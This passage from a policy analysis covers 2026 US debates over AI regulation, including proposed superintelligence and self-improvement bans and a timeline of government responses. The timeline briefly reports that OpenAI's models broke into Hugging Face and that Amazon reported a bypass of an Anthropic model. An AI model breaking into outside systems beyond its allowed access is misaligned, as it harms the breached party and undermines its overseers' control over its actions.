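Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. His question is hard to reconcile with his adviser David Sacks's argument that Anthropic wants regulation because it would profit from it. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that in September, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election and to competition from open models.

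Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, supported Trump and took a call from him on stage the same day. In July, Huang had called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives (Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). That advice is sensible, and it applies to Huang too, because a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

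### Proposals for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar concluded that disclosure rules and 30-day previews are too weak if AI might kill everyone. In September 2026 they proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

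The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. The problem comes from the bill's list of precursors, because a trait such as skill at AI research comes in degrees and current models already have a lot of it. Supporters can answer that a ban has to cover something short of superintelligence, since waiting until superintelligence exists would be too late. Both points are sound, so Congress would have to decide which existing products to give up.

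A ban avoids the need to estimate the danger of each model, but it still depends on a judgement that the chance of catastrophe from the whole class of models is high enough to outweigh the benefits they might bring to medicine, science and ordinary work. Published estimates of that chance are too uncertain to settle whether it is.

In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The ban would target the process that worries many researchers most, without affecting most uses of AI. It is still hard to define, because Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a law would have to specify how much of the work people must still do.

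In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The bill falls between a disclosure requirement and a ban. Of the American proposals, it comes closest to having someone other than the developer estimate a model's danger.

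### What moved officials?

The order of events rules out some explanations for the federal government's actions:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | By late April, officials are working with Anthropic on what becomes the June order |
| June 9–12 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, and Amazon reports a bypass | Export controls on both models |
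| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face | On July 29, Trump says "We're looking at controls" |
| September 8–12 | Coxon resigns, and Amodei calls for slower development | On September 14, Trump calls the danger a hoax |

Company warnings probably contributed to the June order. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it had worked with the government on the approach for ten weeks, so that work would have begun about two weeks after it announced Mythos. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described the risk much as Anthropic did, as models that find unknown flaws and write working exploits. But Britain's AI Security Institute had also tested Mythos, so officials may have been responding to the capability rather than to Anthropic's claims. Warnings about extinction had no visible effect on the order.

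Amazon's call appears to have triggered the order against Anthropic. Officials had not objected to Fable 5 before its release, and they acted within a day of the call, when public opinion could hardly have changed. It is much less certain why they chose such a drastic measure. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes speculation that the administration had singled the company out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against a simple grudge, though it was only a request, whereas Anthropic was threatened with criminal penalties.

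The Hugging Face breach seems to have only briefly changed what Trump said about AI controls. When a reporter asked about the breach, he said the government was looking at controls but had to avoid coming "in second to China" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). In August he complained that Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry 'Out of Business'*).

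Officials used rivalry with China to justify opposite policies. Lutnick cited it as a reason to restrict Anthropic's models, while Trump and Bessent cited it as a reason to leave developers alone. The rivalry alone therefore can't explain whether the government intervenes. It may explain why the government chose an export control, which is meant to keep a model from foreigners while Americans go on using it.

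Public opinion seems to have had little effect on the White House, which hardened its position in September although most Americans wanted more regulation. The role of public opinion in the states is harder to judge. California's legislators cited expert advice and evidence from hearings as their reasons for SB 53, but they also knew that such laws were popular. Hochul said she changed the RAISE Act because it was vaguely drafted. Days before she signed the original bill, Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. An industry-funded political network was also campaigning against the bill's sponsor when she signed it. Her memorandum does not show whether either pressure influenced her.

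### The midterm elections

AI was an issue in the November 2026 midterm campaign, but there is no good evidence that it decided the result. Trump accused Democrats of stoking panic about AI, and in September the Associated Press described AI as a growing political liability. Political committees on both sides of the regulation debate had large budgets, but voters ranked AI well below the economy among their priorities.

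Wins and losses by the candidates these committees supported would be weak evidence of how AI affects votes. Committees often back candidates who are likely to win anyway, and they tend to advertise on whatever subject moves voters, which may not be the one their donors care about. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to survey the same voters before and after the campaign, or compare similar districts where candidates did and did not make AI an issue. Even a clear effect might not mean that voters want rules to prevent catastrophe, because the results would look much the same if they were voting against a local data centre or against losing jobs to AI.
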